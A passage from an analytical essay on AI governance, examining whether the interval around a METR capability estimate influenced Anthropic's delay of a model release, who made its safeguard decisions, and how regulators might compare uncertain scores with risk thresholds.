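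Amodei said he wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it operates) from theft and to improve its alignment. He added that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

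The announcement came 25 days after METR published its estimate, and the measures resemble those that Anthropic had promised to take by the time it reached the twofold threshold. Rodriguez describes these as steps to monitor all of the company's own AI development and make its AI harder to steal. METR's finding may therefore have influenced the delay. But the timing is weak evidence, because Amodei had been calling for slower progress since September, before METR finished its work. Press accounts of his reasons mention higher standards of security and alignment, but not the estimate of 1.9 or the interval around it.

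Even if the estimate did contribute, the interval may not have. A company that saw "about twice as fast" beside a threshold of two would have good reason to prepare, whether the range was 1.8 to 2.0 or 1.5 to 2.8. Showing that the range mattered would require evidence that someone at Anthropic considered its upper end and would have acted differently if that end had been lower. McCandlish's promised comparison with the policy could contain such evidence.

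### Who made the decisions

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the safety policy, made the final decision on safeguards for both Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. They worked from a report by the teams that ran the tests and a critique by a separate internal team, and Anthropic also consulted outside experts. Amodei is a former AI researcher rather than a lay reader, so the process is poor evidence of how non-specialists handle uncertain scores, though it may show how specialists do.

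The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are more likely to include lay readers. Anthropic described them as overseeing the process for Opus 4, and they received the capabilities report. The company's account does not mention any director or trustee asking about a score or its margin, or requesting a change. The published reasons for the later decisions also do not mention a lay reader's interpretation of a range. Such an interpretation could still have influenced a decision, since Anthropic does not publish some of its limits and results for dangerous abilities, and a director might have raised the upper end of an interval privately.

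Companies could show whether ranges influence release decisions without publishing sensitive results. The minutes of a release decision could record the estimate, the range, the rule for comparing them with the limit, and whether anyone proposed a different decision. Researchers could then see whether directors who received a range asked for more testing or stronger safeguards than those who received only the estimate. The records examined here come from a single company, and other developers may give their boards more say or define their margins more carefully.

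Lay readers could soon have a larger role. Mathur reports that Amodei has proposed a law requiring companies to assess risks before training new frontier models or using them internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and regulators could block a release, or even internal use, if they considered the risk unacceptable. Officials would then have to make the kind of judgement that Anthropic made about Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, possibly with intervals just as wide. Unless the law or its regulations specified how to compare a range with a limit, two regulators could reach opposite decisions from the same uplift trial.
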